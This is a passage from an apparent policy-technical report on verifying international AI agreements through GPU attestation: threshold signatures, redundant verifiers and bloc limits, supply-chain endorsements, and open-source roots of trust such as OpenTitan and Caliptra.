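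The simplest way to combine redundant results is for each state to sign its own and for the regulator to count the passes. A threshold signature instead gives the regulator one signature, which at least k of n states must help to make. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one such method, also known as RFC 9591. Suppose three states take part and any two must agree:

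1. The states create a private key and split it into shares. The key is the point where a secret line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on that line. If the line is y = 7 + 4x, the key is 7 and the three shares are 11, 15 and 19. Any two shares determine the line, but one share alone reveals nothing about the key. Real keys are vastly larger, and a threshold above two requires a curve instead of a line.

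2. A coordinator chooses at least two states to sign. Each chosen state generates two secret random numbers, which it must never reuse, and sends the coordinator a public commitment to each.

3. The coordinator sends the chosen states the result to sign and everyone's commitments. Each state compares the result with its own appraisal. If it agrees, it computes a partial signature from its share and its random numbers.

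4. The coordinator adds the partial signatures together. Each state has already multiplied its share by a weight that depends on who is signing. If the first and third states sign, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and 1.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 19 = 7. The sum therefore works as a signature made with the key 7. The random numbers hide the individual shares, and nobody has to reassemble the key.

5. The regulator checks the signature with one public key, just as if a single signer had made it.

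An attacker who controls the coordinator and one of the three states can't forge a result. One state can block a signing attempt by refusing to take part or by sending a bad partial signature. The coordinator can identify a bad partial signature and try again with the other two states. But a dishonest coordinator could also stall, so the states may prefer to exchange messages directly, which Connolly and colleagues allow.

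RFC 9591 describes a trusted dealer that generates the key and distributes the shares, but a dealer that secretly kept a copy of the key could sign alone. Rival states need to be especially careful about this risk. They can avoid it by generating the key jointly, though they will need another specification for that step. They should also archive results with reliable dates, because someone with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break FROST and forge old results.

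A threshold signature proves that enough states signed, but not that they appraised the evidence. If one state's server automatically signs whatever the coordinator sends, a 2-of-3 rule requires only one real appraisal. The signature also doesn't identify which states took part, which a regulator will usually want to know in a dispute.

Separate signatures are therefore better for weekly attestation results. With three or five verifiers, checking them all takes very little extra work. Threshold signatures are more useful for a technical lock, such as the renewable operating license that CNAS proposed. The chip could store one public key and accept a renewal only if enough states had signed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. RFC 9591 is informational and not an Internet standard, so a treaty that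 used FROST would have to specify the version and options.

### How much extra verifiers reduce errors

Suppose three states run verifiers that make mistakes independently. Each wrongly passes 5% of bad evidence, perhaps because it missed the withdrawal of a firmware version, and wrongly fails 2% of good evidence. These rates are illustrative.

Under a 2-of-3 rule, bad evidence passes if exactly two verifiers make a mistake or if all three do:

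3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

The same calculation with 2% shows that the rule fails about 0.1% of good evidence. A 3-of-3 rule passes only 0.05³, or about 0.01%, of bad evidence, but it fails 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, of good evidence, because a single verifier's mistake is enough to fail it.

If the attestations from all 10,000 GPUs are true, a single verifier will produce about 200 false alarms a week. The 2-of-3 rule reduces that to about 12. The 3-of-3 rule, which requires all three verifiers to accept an attestation, raises it to 588, which could easily overwhelm the inspectors.

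The chipmaker, which endorses all the GPUs, could also be corrupt. If the chance of this is 1%, and its false certificates would get bad evidence past every verifier, the 2-of-3 rule passes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725, or about 1.7%, of bad evidence.

| Rule | Good evidence that fails | Bad evidence that passes, honest endorser | Bad evidence that passes, 1% chance of a corrupt endorser |
|---|---|---|---|
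| One verifier | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

More verifiers can bring the last column closer to 1%, but never below it. Bad evidence passes the verifiers only if several of them fail together, so their error rates are multiplied together, but a single failure by the shared endorser is enough to let it through, so the endorser's error rate is added to the total. To get below 1%, the regulator needs another endorser or evidence that doesn't depend on the chipmaker.

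Extra verifiers also help with outages. If one of three verifiers is offline, a 2-of-3 rule can still work, but both of the others have to pass each GPU, so false alarms rise from about 12 a week to 396. The regulator could avoid most of these by waiting a day for the third verifier before acting on a split result.

Assuming that verifiers' errors are independent understates the risk, because an operator that wants to cheat will look for a flaw that several verifiers share and use it on every GPU. If retries are unlimited, it can also keep trying until an attempt passes. If each attempt had a separate 0.7% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten would pass is about 7%, so the rule should limit retries and require that every failed result be kept.

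### How many verifiers each bloc can run

A state could also order its verifier to lie, and allied states could do so together. Let n be the number of verifiers, k the number that must pass a GPU, and b the number controlled by the largest bloc of allied states.

A bloc can certify an altered GPU alone if it controls at least k verifiers. To prevent this, k must be greater than b. A bloc can veto an honest GPU alone if fewer than k verifiers remain outside it. To prevent this, k must be at most n − b. Both conditions together are:

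b < k ≤ n − b

Such a k exists only if n is greater than 2b, so the largest bloc must control fewer than half of the verifiers. If every verifier belongs to one of two rival blocs, the larger bloc controls at least half, so no k can satisfy both conditions, however many verifiers the two sides build.

| Verifiers in each bloc | n | b | Values of k that prevent both abuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | None |
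| 3 and 3 | 6 | 3 | None |
| 1, 1 and 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 2 and 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 5 | 3 | None |

Suppose A, B and a neutral state D each run one verifier, and k is 2, so two of the three must approve. B can't certify its operator's altered GPUs without another state's approval, and A can't block unaltered ones by itself. If the chipmaker's home state, C, were allied with B, it would be a poor replacement for D, because B and C would control two of the three votes. Allied states therefore have to be counted as one.

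If A and B can't agree on any neutral state, they have to choose which abuse to tolerate. With one verifier each, either side can certify alone if k is 1, and either can veto if k is 2. Setting k to 2 is probably safer, provided a split result leads to a joint inspection and not directly to a penalty. A dishonest veto by A would then lead to an inspection of the operator's site. The agreement could cap those inspections at, say, 50 GPUs a month, so that A couldn't use them to disrupt the site.

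Unlike an ordinary vote, an appraisal can also be repeated. Anyone with the same evidence, reference values and policy can run the check again and see which verifier was wrong. This makes lying about the result risky for a state that cares about its reputation, but it doesn't settle disputes about whether the reference values are genuine.

### Choosing a neutral operator

A neutral verifier decides every case on which the rivals disagree, so both sides have a reason to bribe, hack or pressure it. Hidden ownership, as at Crypto AG, would be another danger. If B secretly controlled D's verifier, B would have two of the three votes and could certify whatever it liked.

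Three neutral verifiers in separate states would be much safer than one. With one verifier each for A and B, there would be five in total, and k could be 3. A rival that captured one neutral verifier would control only two votes, so it couldn't certify a GPU alone, and the other three verifiers could still pass an honest one. In general, if each rival has one verifier, the system needs at least 2c + 1 neutral verifiers to survive the capture of c of them.

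Five verifiers would cost up to $6 million a year at the earlier estimate of $1.2 million each, including staff. That is 2% of the price of the 10,000 GPUs. The cost should be lower because the states could share inspectors. They could save more by having one international body run all five verifiers, but the body's managers would then control all five votes.

### Software, evidence and dissent

The limit on blocs applies to software too. If k or more verifiers run the same program, a flaw in it can lead them to certify bad evidence. Suppose all three verifiers share a bug that lets through 4% of bad evidence, and separate mistakes raise the share each one passes to 5%. A 2-of-3 rule then passes about 4% of bad evidence, compared with 0.7% if all the errors were independent.

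Under a 3-of-5 rule, no program should run on more than two verifiers, so the states need at least three programs. The same limit should apply to cloud providers. Separately written programs cost more and will sometimes give conflicting results for untampered GPUs, especially after a firmware update. The states can find many of these conflicts in advance by running all the programs on the same set of good and deliberately altered reports. The programs may still share mistakes if their developers rely on the same unclear NVIDIA documentation.

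The verifiers could share evidence or collect their own. If they share it, each GPU signs one report a week, and any disagreement must come from the verifiers because they all judged the same report. If they collect their own, three verifiers would need 30,000 reports a week, and a GPU's state could change between reports. Shared reports seem better for routine checks, but each country should also be able to challenge perhaps 100 randomly chosen GPUs with its own nonce.

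If the verifiers share one report, they have to decide who chooses its nonce. A dishonest state that chose the nonce alone could send it to the operator a day early. The operator could then have an unaltered GPU sign it, alter the GPU, and submit the saved report when the official check began. To prevent this, every verifier could contribute a random number to the nonce. Each would first publish a hash of its number, so that none could change its number after seeing the others.

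*Distributed Remote Attestation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that uses a shared, tamper-evident record, such as a distributed ledger. It suggests deriving the challenge from a recent, hard-to-predict entry in that record. Endorsers would publish keys and reference values in the same record, and verifiers would publish their results. This would make it harder for the chipmaker to give one state a different manifest without the others noticing. The proposal is at an early stage. Its January 2026 version was set to expire in July and had no security analysis.

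The record should include dissenting results. In the example with independent errors, one verifier objects in about 98% of the cases where bad evidence gets past a 2-of-3 rule. A regulator that kept only the final verdict would lose that warning. But about 576 honest GPUs a week would also draw exactly one objection, far too many to inspect. The verifiers could first update their manifests and appraise the same reports again, which should resolve most of the mistaken objections. Inspectors could then examine the remaining disagreements, starting with GPUs that the same verifier repeatedly rejects.

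Dissent is useful only if the verifiers reach their verdicts separately. A state with a small budget might copy another's answers. To discourage this, each verifier could publish a hash of its result combined with a random number before any verifier revealed its verdict. The public record could contain only hashes, as Wang and colleagues allow, to avoid exposing the operator's firmware details. But a false endorsement would probably produce no dissent, because every verifier would accept the same certificate.

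### Proposals for international AI agreements

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose that rival states build a mutually verified data center that they all trust to run checks without exposing private data. It could be in a neutral location. The states would also install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers. The report rates rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

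*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar facility, in which a verifier would rerun part of a workload to check that the operator had declared it truthfully. It calls the necessary infrastructure "a tall order" and urges states to start developing it early.

A joint facility makes sense when the evidence is highly sensitive. Rerunning a workload requires the operator's model and data, which B is unlikely to copy to several foreign governments. An attestation report is much smaller and less sensitive, so each state can appraise its own copy on a computer it already trusts. National verifiers are therefore more practical for the firmware rule in the example, while a rule about what the GPUs compute might require the joint facility and hardware that all sides trust.

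*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes making the evidence itself redundant through six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last five don't inherently depend on the chipmaker's certificates. If one of them independently caught half of the violations that attestation missed, the 1.7% in the example would fall to about 0.9%, a reduction that adding more verifiers could not achieve.

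The layers suit different rules. A power meter can help show how heavily a GPU is working, but it can't confirm that debugging access is closed. The network taps and sensors need more research, and many of the technologies don't exist yet. Whistleblower programs are closer to ready and could help with the firmware rule, because someone at the site would probably have to install the altered firmware. But they might fail if only two or three loyal employees knew about the change.

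## Endorsements by server builders, importers and inspectors

Every verifier in a treaty system would accept a GPU because NVIDIA certified its key. Other companies and officials also handle that GPU between the factory and the rack, and each could sign a statement about it. Birkholz and colleagues mention one such arrangement, in which an owner runs an endorser that vouches only for the owner's devices. An owner may trust a machine on its own premises more than an identical one elsewhere, because anyone who holds a device can attack it.

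In A, the owner is the operator the regulator is inspecting, so the owner's endorsement isn't enough. The regulator needs endorsers with different interests and should rely on each only for what that endorser can observe.

| Party | What it observes | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Which key went into which chip | Where the chip is now |
| Server builder | Which chips went into which server | That each chip works as its maker claims |
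| Importer | Which crates crossed a border, and their delivery address | What is in the sealed crates |
| Cloud operator | Which servers it installed and repaired | What happens inside the chips |
| Inspector | What stood in a room on one date | What happened before and after the visit |

The server builder is especially useful because it has to install and test every GPU anyway. It could record each GPU's public key at the same time at very little extra cost.

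### Ways to record an endorsement

A platform certificate is a signed parts list for one machine. According to Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2026), it asserts that a specific platform contains particular roots of trust and components. The list can give each component's manufacturer, model and serial number, and builders can add other information. A regulator could therefore require builders to include a hash of each GPU's public key, which is much harder to fake than a serial number on a label.

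The Trusted Computing Group also defines delta platform certificates, which resellers and system integrators use to record changes made after a machine leaves the builder. The group updated the format to version 2.1 in January 2026. NSA's *v2.1 Overview*, part of the agency's documentation for a software tool, already covers that version, but an operator in B might prefer a tool that doesn't come from a US intelligence agency.

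A GPU could also store an endorsement. SPDM, the protocol for querying devices, provides up to eight slots for certificate chains, and the maker normally fills slot 0. On a device that permits it, an owner can certify a key and store the new chain in another slot. An inspectorate could do the same, and regulators elsewhere could then read its certificate from the GPU. But the chipmaker decides whether the extra slots work. NVIDIA doesn't support outside certificates for the security chips in its networking systems, so the regulator should ask about GPUs before designing a scheme around slots.

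AMD offers cloud providers a second identity for its server processors. A processor normally signs with its own key, whose certificate AMD (2023) describes. AMD can instead issue a key to a cloud provider, which loads it onto its processors, and the certificate then names the provider instead of the chip. This helps a customer who wants to know whose machine it is using, but it would hinder a regulator that has to count individual chips. The regulator would also still depend on AMD to issue the key.

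An inspector endorses a GPU by signing a record of the visit. The record should contain each GPU's public key, the inspector's nonce, the GPU's signed answer to it, the server's position, the date and the number of any seal. The signed answer lets someone who wasn't there confirm that the key was in use that day, but only the inspector can vouch that the answer came from a GPU in the room. If the regulator writes these records in CoRIM, the common format for endorsements, other states' verifiers can process them automatically.

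### Apple's hardware checks

Apple runs some AI requests from iPhones and Macs on a cloud service called Private Cloud Compute, which it originally built entirely on its own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple certifies a server. At the factory, Apple inventories the components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again using data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's key. A customer's device will not send data to a server without a valid certificate.

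The accounting firm Ernst & Young (2026) audited this process for the year to April 2026 and concluded that Apple's controls were effective. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part in every session in which the company issues certificates, and each server must pass five checks. The teams also confirm that the offline signing devices have issued no certificates outside these sessions. A regulator could ask NVIDIA for the same control, which would make it harder to issue a certificate secretly.

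The audit is weaker evidence about the buildings, because Apple rents space from three data-center companies and Ernst & Young didn't test their physical security. The accounting firm also forbids outside readers to rely on its report, so a regulator that wanted this kind of assurance would have to commission its own audit.

In mid-2026, Apple extended the service to Google Cloud, where it uses NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple neither owns these machines nor makes their chips, so its position is closer to the regulator's. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. Apple can add entries to the ledger, but nobody can remove them without detection. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires software attestation to rest on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors.

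InfoQ (2026) takes this to mean that an attacker who compromised only one of Intel, NVIDIA and Google couldn't break the chain. That may be right for the host's software, but it is probably too strong a claim for the inside of a GPU. Google Cloud describes Titan as protecting the startup process and the hardware platform, and a chip that monitors a server's startup is unlikely to detect a hidden circuit in the GPU beside it. Google also wanted Apple's business and so had good reason to let Apple track the hardware, an advantage that a regulator lacks.

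### Proof of Cloud

Researchers have extracted signing keys from server processors with equipment that cost under $1,000, but they needed physical access to the machines. A customer therefore wants to know that a server is in a guarded data center. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose that the data-center owner vouch for this alongside the chipmaker.

Rezabek and colleagues' method uses two signed reports. Intel's technology signs one about a protected virtual machine, and a TPM certified by the cloud provider signs the other about the server. The virtual machine links the reports by putting a hash of the TPM's public key into its own. The verifier sends fresh nonces to both the virtual machine and the TPM, then compares measurements that should appear in both reports. An operator who runs the virtual machine at home and borrows a TPM in a real data center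 would produce reports that don't match. They built a version on Google Cloud using Intel processors.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, by Intel engineers Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), describes a simpler scheme in which a server's owner signs a statement that the machine with a certain identity belongs to it. *Mind the Gap*, by Flashbots, a company that runs protected servers for cryptocurrency trading, explains the steps. The cloud provider keeps an inventory of its processors' permanent identities. Intel signs a manifest that ties those processors to a resettable identity for the whole machine, and the provider endorses that identity. If the provider sells the machine, it resets the identity so that the old endorsement no longer applies. If a careless provider skips the reset, the buyer's machine will still appear to be in the provider's data center.

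Both schemes rely on the data-center owner's honesty. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by tampering. That assumption is reasonable for Google when its customer is a small company, but poor for the operator in B, which may gain a great deal from breaking the rule.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies and projects, adds outside checks. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes a public, append-only registry that links processor identities to the facilities where the servers run. Several members must check and sign each entry. This is a better model for a treaty, but the members also have a stake in what gets registered. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists Secret Network and Phala Network as members, and customers will trust their services more if their servers are in the registry. A treaty version should forbid anyone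 from signing for a server they own, rent or supplied.

### The US testing rule for the H200

In January 2026, the US Commerce Department made it easier to get a license to sell NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. One condition is that an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before export (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

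The laboratory confirms four figures from the license application: processing performance, memory bandwidth, the speed of connections to other chips, and the amount of memory packaged with the chip. It can choose a representative sample instead of testing every unit. The rule doesn't mention device keys, firmware or serial numbers. A press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the tests as covering "performance and security", but the rule lists only performance figures.

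The rule doesn't specify who pays the laboratory's fees, but the exporter most likely does, because it chooses the laboratory and submits the certificate. A laboratory that wants repeat business could therefore be as lenient as the plant-paid auditors in the Gujarat trial. However, the rule forbids the laboratory to hold a financial stake in any party to the sale. The bureau can also disqualify a laboratory at any time, and the exporter then loses the easier review until it names another laboratory.

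The laboratory can measure performance on a sample, because GPUs of the same model should be nearly identical. But each GPU has a different key, so to endorse 10,000 individual GPUs, the laboratory would have to start every one, send it a nonce and record the key. At five minutes each, this would take about 830 hours, or roughly four working weeks on five test benches. The laboratory would then have an independent list of keys that could expose backdated certificates.

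### Enrolling one server

Consider server 417 of the operator's 1,250, which holds eight GPUs.

1. NVIDIA certifies an identity key for each GPU.
2. The builder installs the GPUs, sends each a nonce and checks the answers. It then signs a platform certificate listing the server's TPM and the eight GPUs' serial numbers and public keys.
3. GPU 5 fails during transport. A reseller replaces it with GPU 9 and signs a delta certificate to record the change.
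4. The importer signs a record of the server's serial number, its date of entry and the delivery address in B.
5. Two inspectors disconnect the server from the network, challenge all eight GPUs, attach a numbered seal and sign the record of the visit.
6. The regulator's verifier applies the reseller's change to the builder's list and compares the result with the inspectors' record. If the eight keys match and all have valid NVIDIA certificates, the regulator adds them to its registry of device keys.

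Limiting each endorser to what it observed stops a corrupt inspector from declaring an imitation genuine, or NVIDIA from placing a GPU in a building that it has never visited. When the records disagree, the regulator could apply these rules:

| Disagreement | Ordinary explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A GPU in the server has no valid NVIDIA certificate | NVIDIA revoked it, perhaps by mistake | Don't enroll the GPU, ask NVIDIA for the reason and examine the hardware |
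| The builder's list has a different GPU | Someone forgot to record a repair | Enroll the GPU for 30 days and trace the one on the list |
| The builder lists eight GPUs but inspectors find seven | One is away for repair | Treat the eighth as missing until someone produces it or proves its destruction |
| There is no import record | The operator bought the server second-hand | Enroll the server and refer the gap to customs |
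| Two servers' certificates list the same key | Clerical error | Suspend both entries and inspect both servers within two days |

More endorsers will produce more paperwork errors. If the builder, the importer and the inspectors each make a mistake on 1% of servers, about 3% of servers (37 of the 1,250) will have at least one. This is manageable because most of these errors arise only once, at enrollment. The operator shouldn't face a penalty for a mistake in someone else's record but should have to help correct it.

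### What each endorser might lie about

| Endorser | Lie that could pay | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | A key on a laptop belongs to a GPU | The builder, which never installed it, and the inspector, who can't find it |
| Server builder | A server left the factory with fewer GPUs than it really had | The chipmaker, which knows how many GPUs it sold to the builder |
| Importer or reseller | A server went to B when it went elsewhere | The inspector, who can't find it in B |
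| Operator | A missing GPU broke and went to a scrapyard | The repairer or recycler, which never received it |
| Inspector | A missing GPU was present | A second inspector from another state |

Two endorsers who cooperate can defeat many of these checks, so they need to be independent in practice. NVIDIA also sells complete servers, and for those machines its signature as the builder adds almost nothing to its signature as the chipmaker. Even a builder that is a separate company depends on NVIDIA for scarce GPUs and may hesitate to contradict it. A builder based outside C at least answers to a different government. Many of the largest builders are Taiwanese, so an order from Washington to NVIDIA wouldn't automatically bind them.

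The inspectors' governments can also have an interest in the result. Inspectors from state A might record a GPU as missing to embarrass state B, while inspectors from B might favor the operator. Each record should therefore require a signature from each side, or from a neutral state if the two won't work together. If the inspectors disagree about what is in the room, they can challenge the GPU again before they leave.

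### Servers that disappear through resellers

Suppose a builder ships 1,400 servers to a reseller that has an order from the operator in B, and the operator declares 1,250. The regulator might never learn about the other 150, which hold 1,200 GPUs, without the builder's list. It can compare the servers on that list, all certified by the builder, with those that inspectors enrolled, and ask the reseller where any that weren't enrolled went.

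Platform certificates can show that servers are missing, but not where they are. A smuggled server works without its certificate, and its new owner has no reason to present it to anyone. The regulator's best lead is the reseller's sales records, so the builder's contract should require resellers to keep those records and hand them over. Proposals such as the Chip Security Act would put similar duties into law for some exports.

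Empty server shells like those alleged in the Super Micro case would fail enrollment because a shell can't sign a nonce. But a smuggler could enroll real servers and move them afterwards, so the regulator needs to make unannounced visits to check the seals. It should also make an inspection record expire sooner if the operator bought through a reseller with a poor history.

A reseller could also remove GPUs and sell them separately. It might sign a delta certificate stating that it had replaced eight new GPUs with eight old ones, without saying where the new ones went. To prevent this, the regulator can require that every GPU stay on one server's list until it appears on another list or in a signed record of its return or destruction. The reseller would then need a false statement from a second company to hide each GPU.

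### What no added endorser can see

Extra endorsements make it much harder to use a false chipmaker certificate for a GPU that doesn't exist. If NVIDIA certified a key stored on a laptop, the deception would work only if the server builder also listed the key and inspectors accepted an answer from a disconnected server that had no such GPU.

These endorsements give no protection if the GPU exists but its hardware is designed to produce false attestations. The builder would install it, the laboratory would measure its speed and the inspectors would watch it respond, and all of them would sign true statements. The endorsements also give no protection if someone at the factory kept a copy of a real GPU's key.

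Suppose that half of the 1% chance of a corrupt chipmaker in the earlier calculation comes from certificates for nonexistent GPUs, and half from altered chips or copied keys. If there is also a 5% chance that the builder is corrupt and a 10% chance that the inspectors are, and all these chances are independent, the risk from nonexistent GPUs falls from 0.5% to 0.0025%. The 0.5% risk from altered chips or copied keys stays the same, however many endorsers the regulator adds.

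If the GPU could generate a new key pair in front of the inspectors, a copy of the factory key would no longer be enough to imitate it. Newer versions of SPDM support this, provided the chipmaker builds it in. The regulator would still be trusting the GPU's own circuits to generate the new key properly and keep it secret. Images like Apple's can show that someone added or replaced a component on a circuit board, but not whether the maker changed a few circuits in a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

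## Open-source security chips and transfer of ownership

A regulator that doubts the circuits in a GPU could ask for a root of trust whose design anyone can read. A GPU's root of trust is normally a small block of circuits on the same piece of silicon as the processor, while a server's is often a separate chip on the circuit board. Google's Titan chip is the root of trust in servers that hold Google's TPU v5p accelerators, according to dotmagazine (2026). The root of trust starts before the parts around it. It checks the signature on the first firmware, records that firmware's hash, and protects the secret from which the device derives its signing keys.

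With a closed design, only the maker can really vouch for a security chip, because nobody else knows which circuits it should contain. If the design is public, a laboratory in A can read it, look for flaws and compare it with a finished chip. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), customers can buy such a chip from a supplier or manufacture it themselves. A treaty body could therefore commission its own chips and certify their keys, which it can't do for NVIDIA's GPUs.

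### Who controls OpenTitan and Caliptra

Google launched the OpenTitan project in 2018 with lowRISC and other partners, according to OpenTitan. lowRISC, a not-for-profit company founded at the University of Cambridge, maintains the design. Anyone can build and sell a chip from it, but only members in the upper two tiers get the integration and certification documents, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Introduces New Membership Tiers and Deliverables to Accelerate Deployment* (2026). Only the top tier gets a seat on the governing board and early warning of vulnerabilities. A regulator that relied on these chips would want that warning, so it should negotiate for it separately or consider joining the top tier.

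The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the first OpenTitan chip, which had begun shipping in Chromebooks by March 2026. Google expected to install it in its data centers later that year. A second design, Darjeeling, goes inside a larger chip, and OpenTitan (2026) reports its adoption in server processors. One user is Rivos, a startup that has been designing chips for AI servers. Rivos's use of the design may be the closest OpenTitan has come to an AI accelerator, but the project's timeline doesn't list a product that the operator in B could buy.

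Caliptra is a root of trust designed only to be built into other chips, including GPUs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project and form its technical committee, which settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). The other three companies can therefore outvote NVIDIA, but all four are American. The specification, circuit design and firmware are public, and anyone can use them.

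It is unclear whether any AI accelerator on sale contains Caliptra. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* lists accelerators among the chips Caliptra is meant for, and NVIDIA helps govern it, but neither fact shows that a particular GPU has it. The evidence is better for other parts of a server. PUFsecurity (2026), which sells components for Caliptra, says customers have used them in server-management chips from ASPEED and in some memory and networking products. A regulator should ask each accelerator maker to state in writing which design and version its chip contains.

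### How an OpenTitan chip changes owner

OpenTitan separates the silicon creator, which makes the chip, from the silicon owner, which decides what software runs on it. The creator signs the earliest replaceable firmware, called ROM_EXT, and the owner signs everything that starts after it. The chip has an identity key for each of them. The creator certifies the Creator Identity at the factory, while the Owner Identity changes with the owner. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes the process:

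1. The current owner erases its secrets and signs an unlock command. Until the transfer is complete, the chip's attestations report that it is unlocked and don't name an owner.
2. The new owner generates at least three key pairs: one for signing firmware, one for unlocking the chip and one for approving the next owner.
3. The current owner signs the new public keys. The creator can sign them instead, for example after a customer has unlocked a chip and returned it for resale.
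4. The chip restarts with the signed keys in memory, and ROM_EXT checks the signature.
5. ROM_EXT generates a new random secret for the owner and stores the new public keys.
6. The chip restarts with the new owner's firmware. If the signature on that firmware is valid, the chip disables the old owner's keys, locks itself and issues certificates for the new Owner Identity.

| Part of the chip | After the transfer | Who controls it |
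|---|---|---|
| Startup code in read-only memory | Same | Nobody can change it after manufacture |
| ROM_EXT | Same | The creator signs new versions |
| Creator Identity | Same | The creator certifies it |
| Owner's secret and Owner Identity | New | The chip generates them, and the owner can certify the identity |
| Keys for firmware, unlocking and the next owner | New | The new owner |

The creator can't take back a locked chip, because only the current owner's key unlocks it. A newer draft of the protocol aims to let owners transfer chips "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer", as OpenTitan puts it, though a chip that loses its owner through a serious error still needs the manufacturer's help. The draft also lets the current owner name the next one in the unlock command. A regulator should insist that owners do so, because a chip unlocked for anybody would accept the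 keys of whoever intercepted it in transit.

The new secret helps protect the owner's keys from someone at the factory who kept a copy of the old one. As OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* explains, these keys derive from both the factory secret and the random secret from the transfer. A copy of the factory secret therefore isn't enough to calculate them. But someone with that copy could still imitate the Creator Identity and use it to certify a false Owner Identity.

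To prevent this, inspectors should watch the transfer and certify the genuine Owner Identity on the spot. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* allows an owner to certify this identity with its own certificate authority, so everyday checks no longer need the creator's certificates. The owner is still expected to keep a list matching each Owner Identity to its Creator Identity. Without it, the owner couldn't act on a warning from the creator about a particular chip.

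The creator keeps an important power because it signs ROM_EXT, which generates the owner's secret and issues the first certificate for the Owner Identity. If the creator signed an altered version, perhaps on its government's orders, that version could leak the secret. The regulator has some protection because the Creator Identity certificate includes a hash of ROM_EXT, which inspectors can compare with the hash of a version they have reviewed. Installing a different ROM_EXT later may also invalidate the Creator Identity, so a chip altered after enrollment would probably no longer match its registry entry.

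### The two identities in Caliptra

Caliptra derives its identities in layers, as DICE prescribes. The manufacturer certifies the lowest identity, which comes from a secret in the chip's fuses. The next one, the local identity, also depends on "field entropy", random bits that the owner can burn into other fuses. Burning new bits produces a new local identity that someone with only the factory secret can't reproduce. Each fuse can change only once, so an owner can do this only a limited number of times.

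Transferring ownership shifts less control over firmware in Caliptra than in OpenTitan. The manufacturer must sign Caliptra's own firmware, and the owner can require its own signature as well, so the owner can block a new version but can't introduce one alone. For other code on the device, CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* adds a signing key that belongs to the owner. Caliptra's core checks the ownership records and commands, while a separate microcontroller manages the transfer and burns the fuses.

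This division could suit a regulator that distrusts the operator more than the chipmaker, because the operator can't replace the firmware that signs the attestations. A regulator that mainly fears the chipmaker or its government gets more from OpenTitan.

### Who should be the silicon owner

The operator in B bought the machines, so it would ordinarily become the silicon owner. Allowing this would be a serious mistake for a regulator, because the silicon owner signs the firmware that collects measurements and issues the final attestation. An operator with the signing key could write firmware that reports whatever the operator chose.

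The regulator in A could hold the owner's keys instead, but then the government of B would have to accept a rival's firmware in its servers, and it might reasonably fear that A would use the firmware to spy on the site or shut it down. A joint key would be easier to accept. The OpenTitan draft suggests keeping the owner's main key offline and requiring several people to approve its use. If inspectors from A and B both had to approve, neither state could change the firmware alone. Each could also block an urgent security fix, so the agreement should specify what happens to a chip with a known flaw while the two sides disagree.

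OpenTitan also has a fixed-owner mode, which permanently disables ownership transfers. This would stop an operator from pressing the inspectors to hand over a chip later. But in this mode the owner's firmware keys are part of ROM_EXT, which the creator signs. The creator could therefore sign a version of ROM_EXT with different keys, though someone would still have to install it. Ordinary transfer under a joint key seems safer if the maker's government has an interest in the site.

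### What a published design leaves open

An open design can still have flaws. Caspia Technologies (2026) analyzed Caliptra's published circuits and reported 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority findings. It described only one group of these flaws, which would make it easier to force the chip into a protected state with a deliberate electrical glitch. Caspia sells the analysis tool, so the findings need independent confirmation. Still, an outside company could not have run the same analysis on a closed design.

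Laboratories can also attack the finished chip. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC is testing OpenTitan chips with Google and lowRISC to find vulnerabilities and ways to strengthen the hardware, according to the institute's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*. A regulator would also want tests from a laboratory that didn't work with the designers.

Publishing the design doesn't show who saw a chip's secret at the factory. OpenTitan chips can generate their own secrets, or a factory machine can load secrets onto them. Loading is much faster, but it lets whoever controls the machine keep copies. A regulator should require the chips to generate their own secrets and have an observer confirm that they did.

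The closed accelerator around the open block is a harder problem. Caliptra reads an electrical signal from the surrounding chip to determine whether debugging is locked. A chipmaker could wire that signal permanently to "locked", and a correctly working Caliptra block would then sign a false statement. It would also hash whatever firmware the accelerator supplied, even if the accelerator had a hidden way to load something else. Some makers will put more closed circuits between Caliptra and the rest of the chip. Rambus, for example, sells a security unit that sits beside an unmodified Caliptra core and handles the traffic between them.

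### How many chips to destroy

The factory could also build something other than the published design. The regulator can look for this by opening some of the chips and imaging their circuits, which destroys them.

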